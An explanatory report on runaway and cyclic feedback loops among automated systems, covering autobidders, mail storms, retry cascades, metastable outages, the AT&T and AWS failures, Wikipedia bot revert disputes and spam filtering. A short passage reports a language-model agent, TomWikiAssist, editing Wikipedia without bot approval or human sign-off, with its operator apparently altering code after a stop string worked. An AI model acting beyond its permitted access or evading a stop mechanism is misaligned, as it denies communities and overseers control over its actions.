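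In both papers, item values stay fixed from round to round and the autobidders have exact data on them. Neither paper tests its results on bids from a live auction. The Overture and Baidu records come from live auctions, but they are older and do not show whether today's return-on-spend autobidders cycle or behave chaotically in practice.

Advertisers can still get the results they care about when bids are unstable. An autobidder that changes its multiplier in proportion to its surplus meets its target on average over time, as long as the multiplier stays bounded. A monthly report could therefore look fine even if the bids swing every hour. Anagnostides and colleagues also cite two earlier studies showing that closely related bidding methods guarantee at least half the best possible "liquid welfare", even if bids never settle. Liquid welfare is a measure of the total value advertisers receive,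 capped by what they can pay.

A guarantee of half is weak, and results above that minimum vary. In simulations of the two-item market, average revenue and welfare were the same whether the bidders settled or behaved chaotically. In the single-bidder market, both averages were far lower under chaos.

### Why bids usually cycle instead of running away

The two booksellers' programs had no upper limit on their prices, since each calculated its price from the other's. An advertiser usually has a limit, because a click is worth only so much to it. In the Overture example, each climb ends at 60 cents, the value of a click to A. The bids would settle there if A stayed at its limit, but A drops to the minimum and B follows, so the bids cycle.

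Daily budgets also limit the damage, even if someone has set the bid limit far too high. An advertiser with $100 a day can buy 200 clicks at 50 cents but only 20 at $5, and then its ads disappear until the next day. But budgets can also feed a cycle, because a rival that has pushed up the price gets the top place cheaply once the other's budget is gone, and the two can start bidding against each other again the next day.

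Both limits work only if they come from outside the auction. An autobidder predicts a click's value from past data, and the prediction can be too high if worthless clicks, such as those from websites built to attract automated ad spending, are recorded as successes. Advertisers could also remove the limit by basing their maximum bids on each other's. If A and B took turns resetting their maximum bids to 10% above the other's last peak, the peaks would run 60, 66, 73 and 80 cents, and the sawtooth would keep climbing, as the price of the fly book did, until a budget ran out.

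## Why do automatic replies, retries and restarts multiply?

Automatic email replies cost almost nothing to send, so cost doesn't limit them as it limits advertising bids, which stop rising when a click is no longer worth the price. Suppose Ann and Ben both go on holiday and switch on out-of-office responders that answer every message. Ann's last email reaches Ben's mailbox after he has left. Ben's responder replies, Ann's responder answers the reply, and this continues until a person switches one of them off or a mailbox fills up. Each message draws exactly one reply, so the loop gain is 1. If each reply takes ten seconds, the two programs send 8,640 messages a day.

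A mailing list can raise the gain because it sends a copy of each message to every member. If *n* members have responders that answer every message from the others, and the answers go to the whole list, each automatic message draws *n* − 1 replies. With two responders, as with Ann's and Ben's, the number of messages per round stays constant, but with three it doubles each round. The table shows the number of replies in each round after a person sends one message to the list.

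| Responders on the list | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 1,536 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 80 | 320 | 1,280 | 1.3 million |

The messages also flood members who have no responders. On a list with 200 members, the 1,536 messages in the tenth round become about 307,000 deliveries. But members who don't reply don't add to the gain, which depends only on how many replies each message triggers.

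### Mail storms with and without people

A single badly written autoresponder can start a loop on a mailing list that sends each message back to its author as well, because the responder will answer the copy of its own last reply. Williams (2001), in *loops with "out of office/vacation" autoresponders*, described a similar loop between a list he had just started and one member's vacation responder. The list sent out 5,000 messages before anyone caught it. Williams removed the member, but then a second loop seemed to start between that member's mail server and the list's administrative address.

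The two programs in a loop can be of different types. Some mailing lists hold each message for a moderator and notify the sender. Launchpad's bug report *Infinite loops with Auto-Reply* describes a list member who came back from vacation to find 3,500 notices that her message was waiting for approval. Her auto-responder had answered each notice with another away message, which triggered the next notice. The report attributes the loop partly to a misconfigured mail server on her side. Either program could have ended the loop by not replying after the first round.

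People caused most of Microsoft's best-known mail storm, in 1997. An employee emailed Bedlam DL3, a list of about 13,000 people, asking to be removed. Others replied to the whole list with "Me too!" or to tell people to stop. The usual estimate is that the system handled 15 million messages in an hour, a total that about 1,150 emails to the list would produce without any runaway growth. The automatic part came when a mail server crashed while handling a message, restarted, tried to send the same message and crashed again.

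### How mail standards broke the loop

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued rules for automatic replies as RFC 3834. *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004), as the document is titled, uses the programmers' term "sorcerer's apprentice mode" for a fault in which one message triggers several others, each of which triggers the same fault. The three responders on the mailing list have this fault.

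The best-known rule is to label automatic replies with the line "Auto-Submitted: auto-replied" in the header, the part of an email that mail programs read. Responders should not answer a message with this label. If Ann's and Ben's programs both follow the rule, the exchange ends after one reply.

The label fails if one of the programs ignores it. Suppose Ann's responder follows every rule and Ben's follows none. Ben's program answers Ann's labelled reply with an unlabelled one, which Ann's program can't distinguish from a message that Ben typed. Moore therefore also recommends that a responder not send the same notice to the same person more than once in several days, with seven days as the default. Ann's responder has already answered Ben, so it doesn't reply again, whatever Ben's program sends. Three responders that apply this limit to each other can send at most nine replies in all: three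 to the person who wrote first and six among themselves.

Other rules make a loop less likely to start. A holiday notice should go out only if the incoming message names the recipient's address, which excludes most mail from lists. A reply should also go to only one address, so that it can't multiply. An automatic message may carry an empty return address, and responders must not reply to such a message.

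These rules are voluntary, and each has gaps. A limit per sender does little to stop a loop with a help desk that writes from a new address for every ticket. Exchange, Microsoft's mail server software, adds its own label to instruct other Exchange servers not to reply automatically. For other mail programs it adds an older label, which works only if they are "well behaved", according to Microsoft's *Mitigating mail loops when using auto reply in Exchange 2010*. Language-model agents that answer each other by email can get into the same kind of loop.

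Services other than mail are also at risk, as the error-answering servers showed. CISPA reported in 2024 that its researchers had confirmed such loops in software for looking up internet addresses, setting clocks and transferring files, and in six older services. Rossow said at the time that, as far as the team knew, nobody had yet used the weakness in an attack.

### One request becomes sixty-four

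Programs also send unneeded messages when they retry failed requests. Many network failures last only a moment, so a second attempt often succeeds and the user never notices the failure. Retries cause problems when several layers of a system retry at once.

Suppose a phone app asks a web server for a page, the web server asks an account service, and the account service asks a database. The app, the web server and the account service each try a failed request up to four times. If the database keeps failing, one tap on the phone leads to 4 requests to the web server, 16 to the account service and 64 to the database. *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running reliable services, gives the general rule that the numbers of attempts at each layer multiply.

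The full 64 requests arrive only when every attempt fails. If one attempt in ten fails at random, allowing up to four attempts increases the traffic from a layer by just 11%. An engineer who tests a healthy system could easily conclude that its retries add little traffic.

So far, the requests multiply on their way down and then stop. This chain becomes a loop when the retries themselves make the database fail. In an example from Google, a server can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, which come back a second later on top of the next 10,100. Then 200 fail, then 300, and so on. Each failure leads to one retry, so the gain is 1, but the excess demand adds 100 new failures every second.

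Rejecting requests uses capacity, which can keep a server overloaded after demand falls. A minute into the overload, about 6,000 requests a second would be retries. If rejections used no capacity, cutting new demand to 9,000 requests a second would leave room to clear 1,000 retries each second, and the server would catch up in about six seconds. But Google warns that a server may spend so much capacity on requests it can't complete that it stays overloaded even at 9,000 new requests a second.

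The usual remedy is exponential backoff, in which a program doubles its wait after each failure, for example from one second to two, four and eight. The waits should also vary at random, because a thousand programs that fail together and wait exactly two seconds will all retry together. Google also suggests retrying at only one layer and setting a retry budget, such as 60 retries a minute for each running program. When the budget runs out, the program doesn't retry requests that fail.

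### Overload that outlives its trigger

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "metastable failure" for a breakdown that continues after its original cause has gone. A system prone to such failures can either work normally or stay overloaded under the same demand. It recovers from a small disturbance, but a large one pushes it from normal operation into lasting overload.

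A simulation in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how the tipping point arises. In it, a server can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. The program sending the requests repeats any request that goes unanswered for four steps.

The server can answer 140 requests in four steps. While the queue is shorter than that, answers arrive in time and no requests are repeated. If a burst of demand makes the queue longer, each request goes out at least twice, so the server receives about 60 requests per step instead of 30. It can answer only 35, so the queue grows by about 25 each step, even after the burst ends. Once the wait passes eight steps, requests go out a third time, and the server uses more and more of its capacity to answer duplicates of requests it has already served.

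A cap on retries may not help. Even with only one retry per request, traffic stays at about 60 per step, well above the 35 the server can handle. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that exponential backoff removed the failure in their model, but they prefer to have the server process original requests before retries, which avoids the longer waits that backoff causes.

They argue that the underlying fault is a cycle among components that are each stabilising on their own. A retry gets a lost request through, and a queue helps a server cope with a burst, but a long queue causes retries, which lengthen the queue further. The two booksellers' pricing rules combined badly in the same way. Such a cycle can also cause oscillation rather than collapse. At a large gaming platform they studied, the number of active servers repeatedly rose and fell.

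*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) explains why companies run systems that can fail this way. Suppose a database can handle 300 requests a second. If a cache, a store of recent answers, handles 90% of requests, the service can take 3,000 a second. This saves the company from running a much larger database, but if the cache fails at full load, the database receives ten times the requests it can handle. If those requests time out before the database can answer them, the cache gets no answers to store and can't refill.

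Huang's team looked for real cases in public incident reports, more than 600 of them according to the paper's conference slides (Huang, 2022). They identified 21 metastable failures and added one from inside Twitter. Retries sustained more than half of the public cases. About 45% were triggered at least partly by engineering errors such as faulty updates or hidden bugs, and about 35% involved a surge in demand. Outages of four to ten hours were the most common, and one at IBM lasted over three days.

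These figures don't measure how common such failures are. Companies tend to publish reports on their worst outages, many reports leave out details, and Huang and colleagues had to judge which cases qualified, marking several as only plausible. They have better evidence about severity. Metastable failures caused at least four of the 15 major outages over a decade at Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power and storage that a great many websites and apps depend on.

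The pattern was known before it was named. On his blog, AWS engineer Marc Brooker recommended the original paper but thought it overstated its novelty, because people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew such problems well (Brooker, 2021). Predicting these failures in a particular system remains hard. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines mathematical models, simulations and test versions of a service to work out when the service becomes vulnerable, but it demonstrates the method on a simple example.

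### Why restarting can make things worse

Engineers often restart a stuck program, but in an overloaded group of servers, a restart can keep the failure going. When one server crashes, the others take over its work and may crash as well. Each server that restarts then has few others to share the group's traffic with, and crashes again.

In an example from Google, a service runs well at 10,000 requests a second but starts crashing at 11,000. Reducing traffic to 9,000 won't stop the crashes. If only a tenth of the servers are up at any moment, traffic must fall to about 1,000 requests a second before they can stay up long enough for the rest to come back up.

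Restarts can also spread a failure when demand is normal. This happened to AT&T, then the largest American long-distance telephone company, on Monday 15 January 1990. Kemp (1990), in *AT&T Crash Statement*, reproduced the company's technical report, which gives this sequence:

1. At about 2:30 pm, a telephone switch in New York had a minor hardware fault. It stopped accepting new calls for four to six seconds while it reset, and it sent its neighbours a message to hold their calls.
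2. The neighbouring switches recorded that the New York switch was out of service.
3. The New York switch recovered and began sending calls again. At the first one, a processor in each neighbouring switch started updating its record to show that New York was back.
4. For several seconds during this update, a software flaw left the processor vulnerable. Two call messages from New York less than a hundredth of a second apart damaged its data, and it went out of service to reset.
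5. A backup processor took over. A second pair of closely spaced messages disabled that one too, which cut the neighbouring switch off from the signalling network.

The neighbouring switch then recovered and started sending calls, which put its own neighbours through steps 3 to 5. Larry Seese, AT&T's director of technology development, called this a chain reaction in an interview reproduced in Telephone World's *The Crash of the AT&T Network in 1990*. Under the old software, he said, a recovering switch announced its return and its neighbour double-checked. In mid-December AT&T had loaded new software into all 114 switches. The new software treated the first call from a recovering switch as the announcement, so that switches could respond faster.

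Sims (1990) reported in *A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption* that about half of the long-distance calls on the network failed for much of the afternoon and night. Traffic was lighter than on a normal Monday, so heavy demand did not start the failure. Engineers tried their standard procedures without success, then stabilised the network by suspending signalling traffic on the backup links, which reduced the number of messages reaching the vulnerable processors. The last link was clear at 11:30 pm, nine hours after the first fault.

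A modest cut in traffic could have had a large effect, because two messages had to arrive close together to trigger the flaw. If messages arrive at random, halving their number cuts the number of close pairs to about a quarter. Each recovering switch would then disable far fewer of its neighbours, and once each disables fewer than one on average, the failures die out.

The AT&T outage combined a shared fault with a feedback loop. Every switch had the same flaw, but a switch cut off from its neighbours would have reset within seconds and stayed up. The failures lasted because each switch's recovery could bring down others, whose recovery could bring it down again. Laboratory tests of the new software had missed this problem. AT&T blamed an unusual combination of events, but that combination kept recurring in the network for nine hours.

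### The AWS outage of October 2025

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an outage that began with a single accident of timing and led to loops that kept parts of the service down long after engineers had repaired the original fault. The outage lasted from 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October 2025 until 2:20 pm the next day.

DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into the numerical addresses of machines. One automated system, the Planner, regularly drew up a new list of addresses. Three copies of a second system, the Enactor, put the lists into effect. AWS ran the copies independently in different places so that the work would continue if one failed.

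One Enactor checked that its list was newer than the one in use and began applying it, but ran into unusually long delays. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer lists, and a second Enactor applied one of the latest and started deleting old ones. At that moment the slow Enactor, relying on a check that was now out of date, reached DynamoDB's main address and overwrote the new list with its old one. The second Enactor's clean-up then deleted the old list, which left DynamoDB with no addresses.

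Programmers call this a race condition, a fault whose outcome depends on which of two processes acts first. It was not a loop, because neither Enactor responded to the other's mistake by making another, and a single unlucky sequence caused all the damage. The empty record stayed empty because the deletion left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair. Disconnecting the two programs at that point would not have restored the addresses. A summary of a later AWS talk, *AWS re:Invent 2025*, mentions three Enactors in the race instead of two, which makes the sequence more complicated but still not a loop.

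Engineers had restored the addresses by 2:25 am, and programs could soon pick them up. But the missing record wasn't the only problem, and customers still couldn't start new virtual servers, the rented machines on which much of AWS's business runs.

The program that manages AWS's physical machines holds a lease on each one, which it must renew every few minutes. The renewals depended on DynamoDB, so leases kept expiring while DynamoDB was down, for more than two and a half hours. When DynamoDB returned, the program tried to renew them all. There were so many that attempts timed out before finishing, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls the result "congestive collapse". It was a metastable failure, because the overload continued after its original cause was gone.

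AWS had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 am, after several other attempts, engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting some of the manager's computers. Restarting helped in this case because it emptied the queues. The manager had renewed every lease by 5:28 am, three hours after the original fault was fixed. This was a runaway loop, but much of it ran inside one system, whose timeouts refilled its own queue, while the booksellers' loop ran between two independent programs.

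The next delay was an ordinary backlog. New virtual servers started, but the system that connects them to the network had hours of queued updates to work through. Connection times returned to normal at 10:36 am, after engineers reduced the load. Work that arrives faster than a system can finish it can create a backlog lasting hours, even without feedback.

That backlog fed another loop in the load balancers, which spread traffic across many servers. An automatic health check removes a server that doesn't respond and restores it when it does. The checks were testing new servers whose network connections weren't ready, so healthy equipment repeatedly failed a check, dropped out, then passed and returned.

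The constant changes also overloaded the health-check system and delayed its checks. The delays triggered an automatic procedure that took whole groups of load balancers out of service, which left some applications without enough capacity. At 9:36 am engineers switched that procedure off, and the usable equipment returned to service. It is less clear whether this part was a runaway loop, because AWS does not establish whether the delayed checks caused more checks to fail.

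The company is fixing each type of fault differently. It switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the race condition. It is adding a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when health checks fail. It also plans to test the lease manager's recovery at scale and to slow incoming work in the network system based on queue length. A better check on the age of an address list could have prevented the first failure, but it would not have helped a lease manager that was already too far behind to catch up.

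## Do Wikipedia's editing bots really fight each other?

Two Wikipedia bots can undo each other's edits for years, and researchers disagree about how often this amounts to a conflict. These edits don't slow anything down, so they are easier to miss than mail storms and retry loops, which overload systems.

Wikipedia's editors have created thousands of programs, called bots, to do repetitive work. These bots remove vandalism, check spelling, repair links and carry out people's decisions, such as renaming a category. In 2014 bots made about 15% of all edits across Wikipedia's language editions.

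Wikipedia keeps old versions of its pages, so any editor, human or bot, can undo a change by restoring an earlier version. Wikipedians call this a revert. When people revert each other repeatedly on one page, they usually disagree about its content.

### The study that found fighting

In *Even good bots fight* (2017), Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues used reverts to measure disagreement between bots. They took the edit histories of 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010 and computed a digital fingerprint of the whole article after each edit. If a fingerprint matched an earlier one, the edit had restored an old version. They counted this as a revert of whoever had made the first edit after that version.

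The researchers looked for bots among accounts that had "bot" in their names or official bot status. They checked the user pages of these 6,627 accounts and confirmed that 1,549 were bots.

On English Wikipedia, bots reverted other bots an average of 105 times each over the ten years, compared with an average of 3 for people. Bots averaged 24 such reverts on German Wikipedia and 185 on Portuguese Wikipedia.

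The averages are high mainly because bots make so many edits. Reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of people's, and the gap between German and Portuguese disappeared once Tsvetkova and colleagues allowed for how much the bots edited. The Oxford Internet Institute, where the team worked, said in a press release that the English figure was "three times the rate of human reverts", but the English average of 105 is 35 times the human average of 3.

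Successive reverts between two bots typically came about a month apart, while the gaps for people clustered around two minutes, 24 hours and a year. Tsvetkova and colleagues suggest that this is partly because bots work through articles systematically, whereas a person can watch a few pages and react at once. Bots were also more likely to take turns reverting each other, while between two people, one usually did all the reverting.

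"Even Good Bots Fight" concludes that "benevolent bots that are designed to collaborate may end up in continuous disagreement". It attributes this to editors creating bots individually, with no formal way to coordinate with other owners. But it also says that reverting each other was a small part of what bots did, and that the conflict had probably ended by 2017. Most of the conflict involved bots that maintained links between language editions, a job that a central database called Wikidata began taking over in 2013.

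### Reading the edits behind the counts

*Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) repeated the study with new data and reached a very different conclusion. Geiger and Halfaker had both edited Wikipedia for more than ten years, and Halfaker worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts it. Their experience helped them interpret what the bots were doing, though it may also have made them more sympathetic to how Wikipedia runs its bots. They published their data and code so that others could check the results.

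A dataset of bot-to-bot reverts from seven Wikipedia language editions up to the end of 2016 contains 924,945 reverts, including 561,936 in articles. In 93.9% of the article reverts, the reverted bot never reverted the other bot back on the same article.

This is compatible with the first study's finding that bots take turns, because that study followed each pair of bots across all articles. If bot A reverts bot B on the article about Estonia, and B reverts A a month later on the article about Niels Bohr, the first study counts the second revert as a reply, while Geiger and Halfaker treat the two reverts as separate events.

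They then looked at individual cases, one of which involved a redirect, a page that only forwards readers to another title. In July 2008 an editor renamed the article on relations between Japan and the United States, and its old title became a redirect to the new one. In February 2009 another editor added spaces around the dash in the title. The redirect now led to a second redirect, so a bot called Xqbot changed it to point straight to the article. Later that year a third editor removed the spaces, and a bot called DarknessBot changed the redirect back.

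DarknessBot and Xqbot were running the same code to do the same job, and each edited the redirect only because a person had renamed the article. The logs record this as DarknessBot reverting Xqbot.

Other bots undo each other's work as part of a routine. On the page where English Wikipedia's editors report vandals, some bots post reports and others remove them once an administrator has decided. Geiger and Halfaker found 54,946 bot-to-bot reverts on that page.

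A striking example is Addbot, which made 146,614 reverts on English Wikipedia between 5 and 25 March 2013 by removing links that other bots had added. Articles had carried hidden lists of links to the same subject in other languages, and Addbot deleted those that Wikidata had made redundant. Its operator, Adam Shoreland, had applied for permission on 14 February, and English Wikipedia's reviewers approved the task within two days.

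Addbot shows how badly a count of reverts can mislead, but the first study did not get this case wrong, because that study's data ends before 2013. The Addbot figure is also puzzling. Geiger and Halfaker count only 99,694 bot-to-bot reverts in English articles for all of 2013, so the figure must include other pages or come from a different kind of count.

### How much of it was conflict?

Nobody could check hundreds of thousands of reverts by hand, so Geiger and Halfaker sorted them by edit summary, the short note that an editor can attach to an edit. English Wikipedia requires its bots to leave informative ones. They wrote more than 60 text patterns to match different kinds of work, checked random samples of the matches, and then examined what was left to find new patterns. The results for English articles were:

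| What the reverting bot was doing | Share of bot-to-bot reverts |
|---|---|
| Updating or removing links between language editions | 49.4% |
| Fixing redirects | 45.2% |
| Other routine work, such as updating notices and categories | 2.6% |
| Taking part in a conflict that the researchers had identified | 1.4% |
| Other edits with "revert" in the summary | 0.4% |
| Unclassified | 1.1% |

Only the last three rows are likely to contain conflicts. These groups made up 3.5% of the reverts in articles across all seven editions, and Geiger and Halfaker give 4% as a cautious upper limit.

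For a closer estimate, they kept only reverts made within 180 days of the original edit, and only where the same two bots had more than one revert between them on that page. In the three groups that might contain conflicts, 3,007 reverts met both conditions, or about 0.5% of all bot-to-bot reverts in articles.

Repeated reverts on one page are weak evidence of conflict by themselves. If people keep renaming an article, for example, the bots that maintain its links will keep undoing each other's edits. By Geiger and Halfaker's counts, 30,642 reverts met both conditions, and about nine in ten of those were routine work.

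### Three real conflicts

In July 2016 two bots got into a real loop over references:

1. Cyberbot II looked for references with dead web links and was supposed to add a link to an archived copy. Because of a bug, it deleted part of the reference instead.
2. AnomieBOT, which repaired broken references, restored the missing part.
3. Cyberbot II deleted it again.

The bots made 41 reverts in four days on the article about the Central African Republic's foreign relations. They made 396 across 15 articles. Several editors alerted Cyberbot II's developer, who switched it off, fixed the bug and switched the bot back on. Cyberbot II's edit summaries had read "Rescuing 1 sources" throughout, so even someone who read them carefully would have missed the fault.

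The exchange was endless and had a loop gain of 1, because each edit led to one more. Without AnomieBOT, Cyberbot II would probably have damaged each reference once and then had nothing left to delete.

A much slower exchange lasted from April 2010 to October 2012. On Wikipedia, a link can show different words from the title of the page it leads to. Mathbot, which maintained lists of mathematics topics, always filled in those words, even when they repeated the title. FrescoBot removed the repetition every month or two, and Mathbot put it back at its next daily update. The bots made 41 reverts before somebody raised the problem and a developer fixed it. Readers saw the same link either way, which may be why nobody noticed for so long.

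In the third case, neither bot had a bug. In August 2009, editors decided to change the category name "Super NES games" to use the console's full name. An administrator instructed Cydebot to move the articles but forgot to update the page RussBot relied on, which still listed the short name as correct. RussBot moved the articles back, and Cydebot moved them again. RussBot's developer noticed, corrected the page and asked Cydebot's developer to prevent a repeat.

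People can also disagree about what a bot should do. Mathbot's lists linked to redirects and to pages that list several meanings of a term. English Wikipedia's guidelines discourage such links, and other bots kept changing them. Mathbot's developer defended the links as useful to mathematics editors. After two months and 17,500 words of debate, editors agreed that Mathbot would follow the guidelines in the main lists and keep separate lists for the mathematics editors.

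### Who can stop a bot?

On English Wikipedia, a volunteer committee called the Bot Approvals Group reviews bots before they run. It has existed in some form since 2004 and approves each task separately. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, applicants must show that a bot is harmless and useful, and that other editors agree with the task. The group usually starts with a short supervised trial. Bots should normally make no more than 20 edits a minute unless explicitly approved to go faster.

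A bot's operator is responsible for repairing any damage it causes. Many bots have a stop button that other editors can use, and administrators can block a bot's account if it malfunctions or goes beyond its approved task. English Wikipedia had about 1,250 administrators when Geiger and Halfaker wrote. The community can also re-examine a task and withdraw approval for it.

Tsvetkova and colleagues knew that bots needed approval, but found that owners had no formal way to coordinate with each other. Approval covers one bot's task at a time, and it didn't prevent the loops involving Cyberbot II and RussBot, which were both approved. A trial can't easily reveal a bug that appears later or an instruction that an administrator will forget to update.

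Blocking a bot ends a loop whatever its cause, but somebody has to notice the loop first. Geiger and Halfaker report that Wikipedians had already found and resolved every real conflict in their study.

### What survives of the first study

Tsvetkova and colleagues were right that bots often revert each other and that two useful bots, such as Mathbot and FrescoBot, can do so for years. But their counts don't show that most of these reverts were disagreements. The bots that reverted others most, including Xqbot, specialised in links between language editions, work that Geiger and Halfaker classify as routine maintenance.

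Geiger and Halfaker's estimate depends heavily on how they classified reverts involving links between languages. About 16,500 of the repeated reverts made within 180 days were of this kind. If a fifth of those were real disagreements, the share of conflict would rise from 0.5% to about 1.1%. Their checks make a large error less likely, but they acknowledge that they could not examine other languages as closely as English. Their estimate also covers the whole period to 2016, so the share may have been higher in the years the first study covered.

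Later work hasn't resolved the disagreement. In *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (2024), Taha Yasseri, who co-wrote the first study, repeats that some pairs of bots reverted each other for years without anyone stepping in. He adds that other bots revert about 2% of bot edits in some language editions.

In *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, Newcomb and Mangane examined four prolific bots on English Wikipedia, using edits from the first three weeks of January 2019, and found no conflict between bots. Two of the bots mostly reverted themselves as they updated lists and tables. A third, RonBot, wrongly added footballers' articles to a maintenance category, and people undid many of those edits. The study covered too short a period to rule out slow loops. FrescoBot ran only every month or two, so three weeks would have captured at most one round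 of its exchange with Mathbot.

To identify a conflict, researchers need to know what triggered each edit, not just that two bots undid each other's work. Geiger and Halfaker found no general method that could separate conflict from routine work using only the recorded details of the edits. They had to read the edits, the bots' approved tasks, and the discussions around them.

### Language-model agents as editors

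In March 2026 a language-model agent began editing under the name TomWikiAssist. The agent was built with Anthropic's model Claude and wrote several new articles, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*. Gizmodo reports, citing the agent's blog, that it chose its topics and made changes without human approval. Editors recognised the writing as machine-made and blocked the account, which had no approval to run as a bot.

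One editor also posted a string of characters designed to make Claude-based systems stop. It worked once but failed a few days later, and another editor found evidence that the operator had changed the agent's code in between. The agent then posted a complaint about the editors' conduct, and they removed its remaining access. Later that month, the Reporters' Lab article *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* reported a new guideline that tightened the limits on AI-generated text.

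This dispute was between an agent and people, so it isn't evidence of a loop between automated systems. But if two such agents started reverting each other, the methods of both large studies could miss it, because they identified bots by account names, official status and lists kept by editors. TomWikiAssist had neither "bot" in its name nor official bot status. In data sorted this way, a loop between two agents like it would look like an edit war between two people.

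## Has the contest between spam generators and spam filters escalated without limit?

Spammers want email filters to fail, so each side has a reason to respond to the other's latest change. Wikipedia's bots, by contrast, mostly undo each other's work by accident.

### How a filter scores a message

A filter can learn to recognise spam by counting how often each word appears in messages that people have marked as spam and in legitimate ones. Suppose it finds these frequencies:

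| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of legitimate mail containing it | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| prize | 40% | 2% | 20 |
| free | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| meeting | 2% | 20% | 0.1 |

The filter multiplies the factors of the words in a message. If spam and legitimate mail are equally common, the odds that a message with "free" and "prize" is spam are 5 × 20, or 100 to 1. Adding "meeting" cuts the odds to 10 to 1. This method is called naive Bayes, "naive" because it treats each word as independent of the others.

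The filter also needs a threshold. SpamBayes, a filter that scores words in a similar way, has two thresholds, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020). It labels messages that score between them "unsure".

When spammers change their wording, they also change the filter's next training data. If they start putting "meeting" in half of all spam, the word's factor after retraining is 50% divided by 20%, or 2.5, and it now counts against a message. A genuine invitation to a free meeting that used to score 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 now scores 5 × 2.5 = 12.5, even though its wording is the same.

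### Spam filtering as a game

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled this contest as a game between a filter and a sender:

1. The filter learns from mail that nobody has disguised.
2. For each spam message the filter would catch, the sender finds the cheapest set of changes that gets it through. The sender makes them only if they cost less than delivery is worth.
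3. The filter works backwards. When a message looks innocent, it checks whether the message could be the cheapest disguise for some piece of spam, and raises the odds of spam accordingly.

In the experiments, the sender gained 20 points for getting a message through and lost one point for each added word, so the sender could add up to 20 words. In another version, the sender could only replace words with synonyms, and lost one point for each replacement.

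The filter gained a point for each correct decision, lost a point for each spam message it let through, and lost 10, 100 or 1,000 points for blocking a legitimate message. With a penalty of 10, blocking a message gives a better expected score than letting it through only if the odds of spam exceed 5.5 to 1. With a penalty of 1,000, the odds must exceed 500.5 to 1, so the "free prize" message would get through.

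Dalvi and colleagues tested the filters on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. The table shows how many spam messages each filter missed and, in brackets, how many legitimate messages it blocked.

| Filter and spam | Penalty 10 | Penalty 100 | Penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, undisguised spam | 94 (2) | 124 (1) | 165 (1) |
| Ordinary filter, added words | 481 (2) | 481 (1) | 481 (1) |
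| Adapted filter, added words | 93 (0) | 123 (0) | 164 (0) |
| Ordinary filter, synonyms | 408 (2) | 413 (1) | 414 (1) |
| Adapted filter, synonyms | 164 (1) | 196 (0) | 229 (0) |

Adding words to spam got every message past the ordinary filter, but adapting the filter fully restored its performance. Substituting synonyms got fewer messages past the ordinary filter, but adapting the filter restored less of the performance it had lost.

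The model assumes that each side knows the other's costs and that the sender knows exactly how the filter works. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, call such perfect knowledge unrealistic and study how a sender could learn enough about a filter from outside. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) criticizes the model for letting each side adapt only once.

Dalvi and colleagues ran an experiment with repeated rounds between a spam filter and a sender who could add words to messages. The two sides never settled, and the filter's performance alternated between two values. Words that the filter counted as signs of legitimate email in one round appeared in so much spam that the retrained filter stopped counting them that way. The sender then dropped those words, they became rare in spam, and the next filter counted them as signs of legitimate email again.

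The experiment produced a cycle rather than a runaway loop. But its sender had a fixed vocabulary and budget and couldn't invent new kinds of tricks, so the result doesn't rule out escalation outside the model.

### What programs do and what people do

Much of the routine work on both sides is automated. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) studied Storm, a botnet, or network of infected computers that criminals control remotely. Storm's central servers sent out message templates and lists of addresses. Each infected computer then generated a different message for every address and reported which messages it had delivered.

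Defenders also responded automatically. One shared blacklist collected the addresses of machines that sent mail to decoy accounts. About 81% of the Storm computers that sent delivery reports appeared on it. Most of these were listed before the researchers saw them receive orders to send spam, and half of the rest were listed within an hour and a half afterward. At most of the mail domains in the study, a computer delivered less spam once it was listed.

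The larger changes on both sides needed human developers. Blacklists pushed spammers to send mail through other people's computers, which led to large botnets. Filters that analyzed the text pushed spammers to write programs that vary each message. Filter developers had to find new features for their filters to measure. Dalvi and colleagues wanted to automate more of this work but expected that filters would always need regular human intervention.

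Storm's delivery reports could have completed an automatic loop if its servers had used them to rewrite the spam templates, but *Spamalytics* does not show that the servers did this.

### When spam stops paying

Sending spam is profitable only while the average message earns more from sales than it costs to send. Suppose spam earns $500 for every million messages that reach an inbox, and a million messages cost $4 to send. If a filter lets 10% through, the sender takes in $50 per million sent. At 0.8% the sender breaks even, and below that the sender loses money.

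Until that point, a better filter can lead to more spam. If it halves the share of messages that get through, a sender must send twice as many to make the same number of sales. Kanich and colleagues write that filters pushed spammers to send more, and that sending as much as possible probably maximises profit when email is so cheap.

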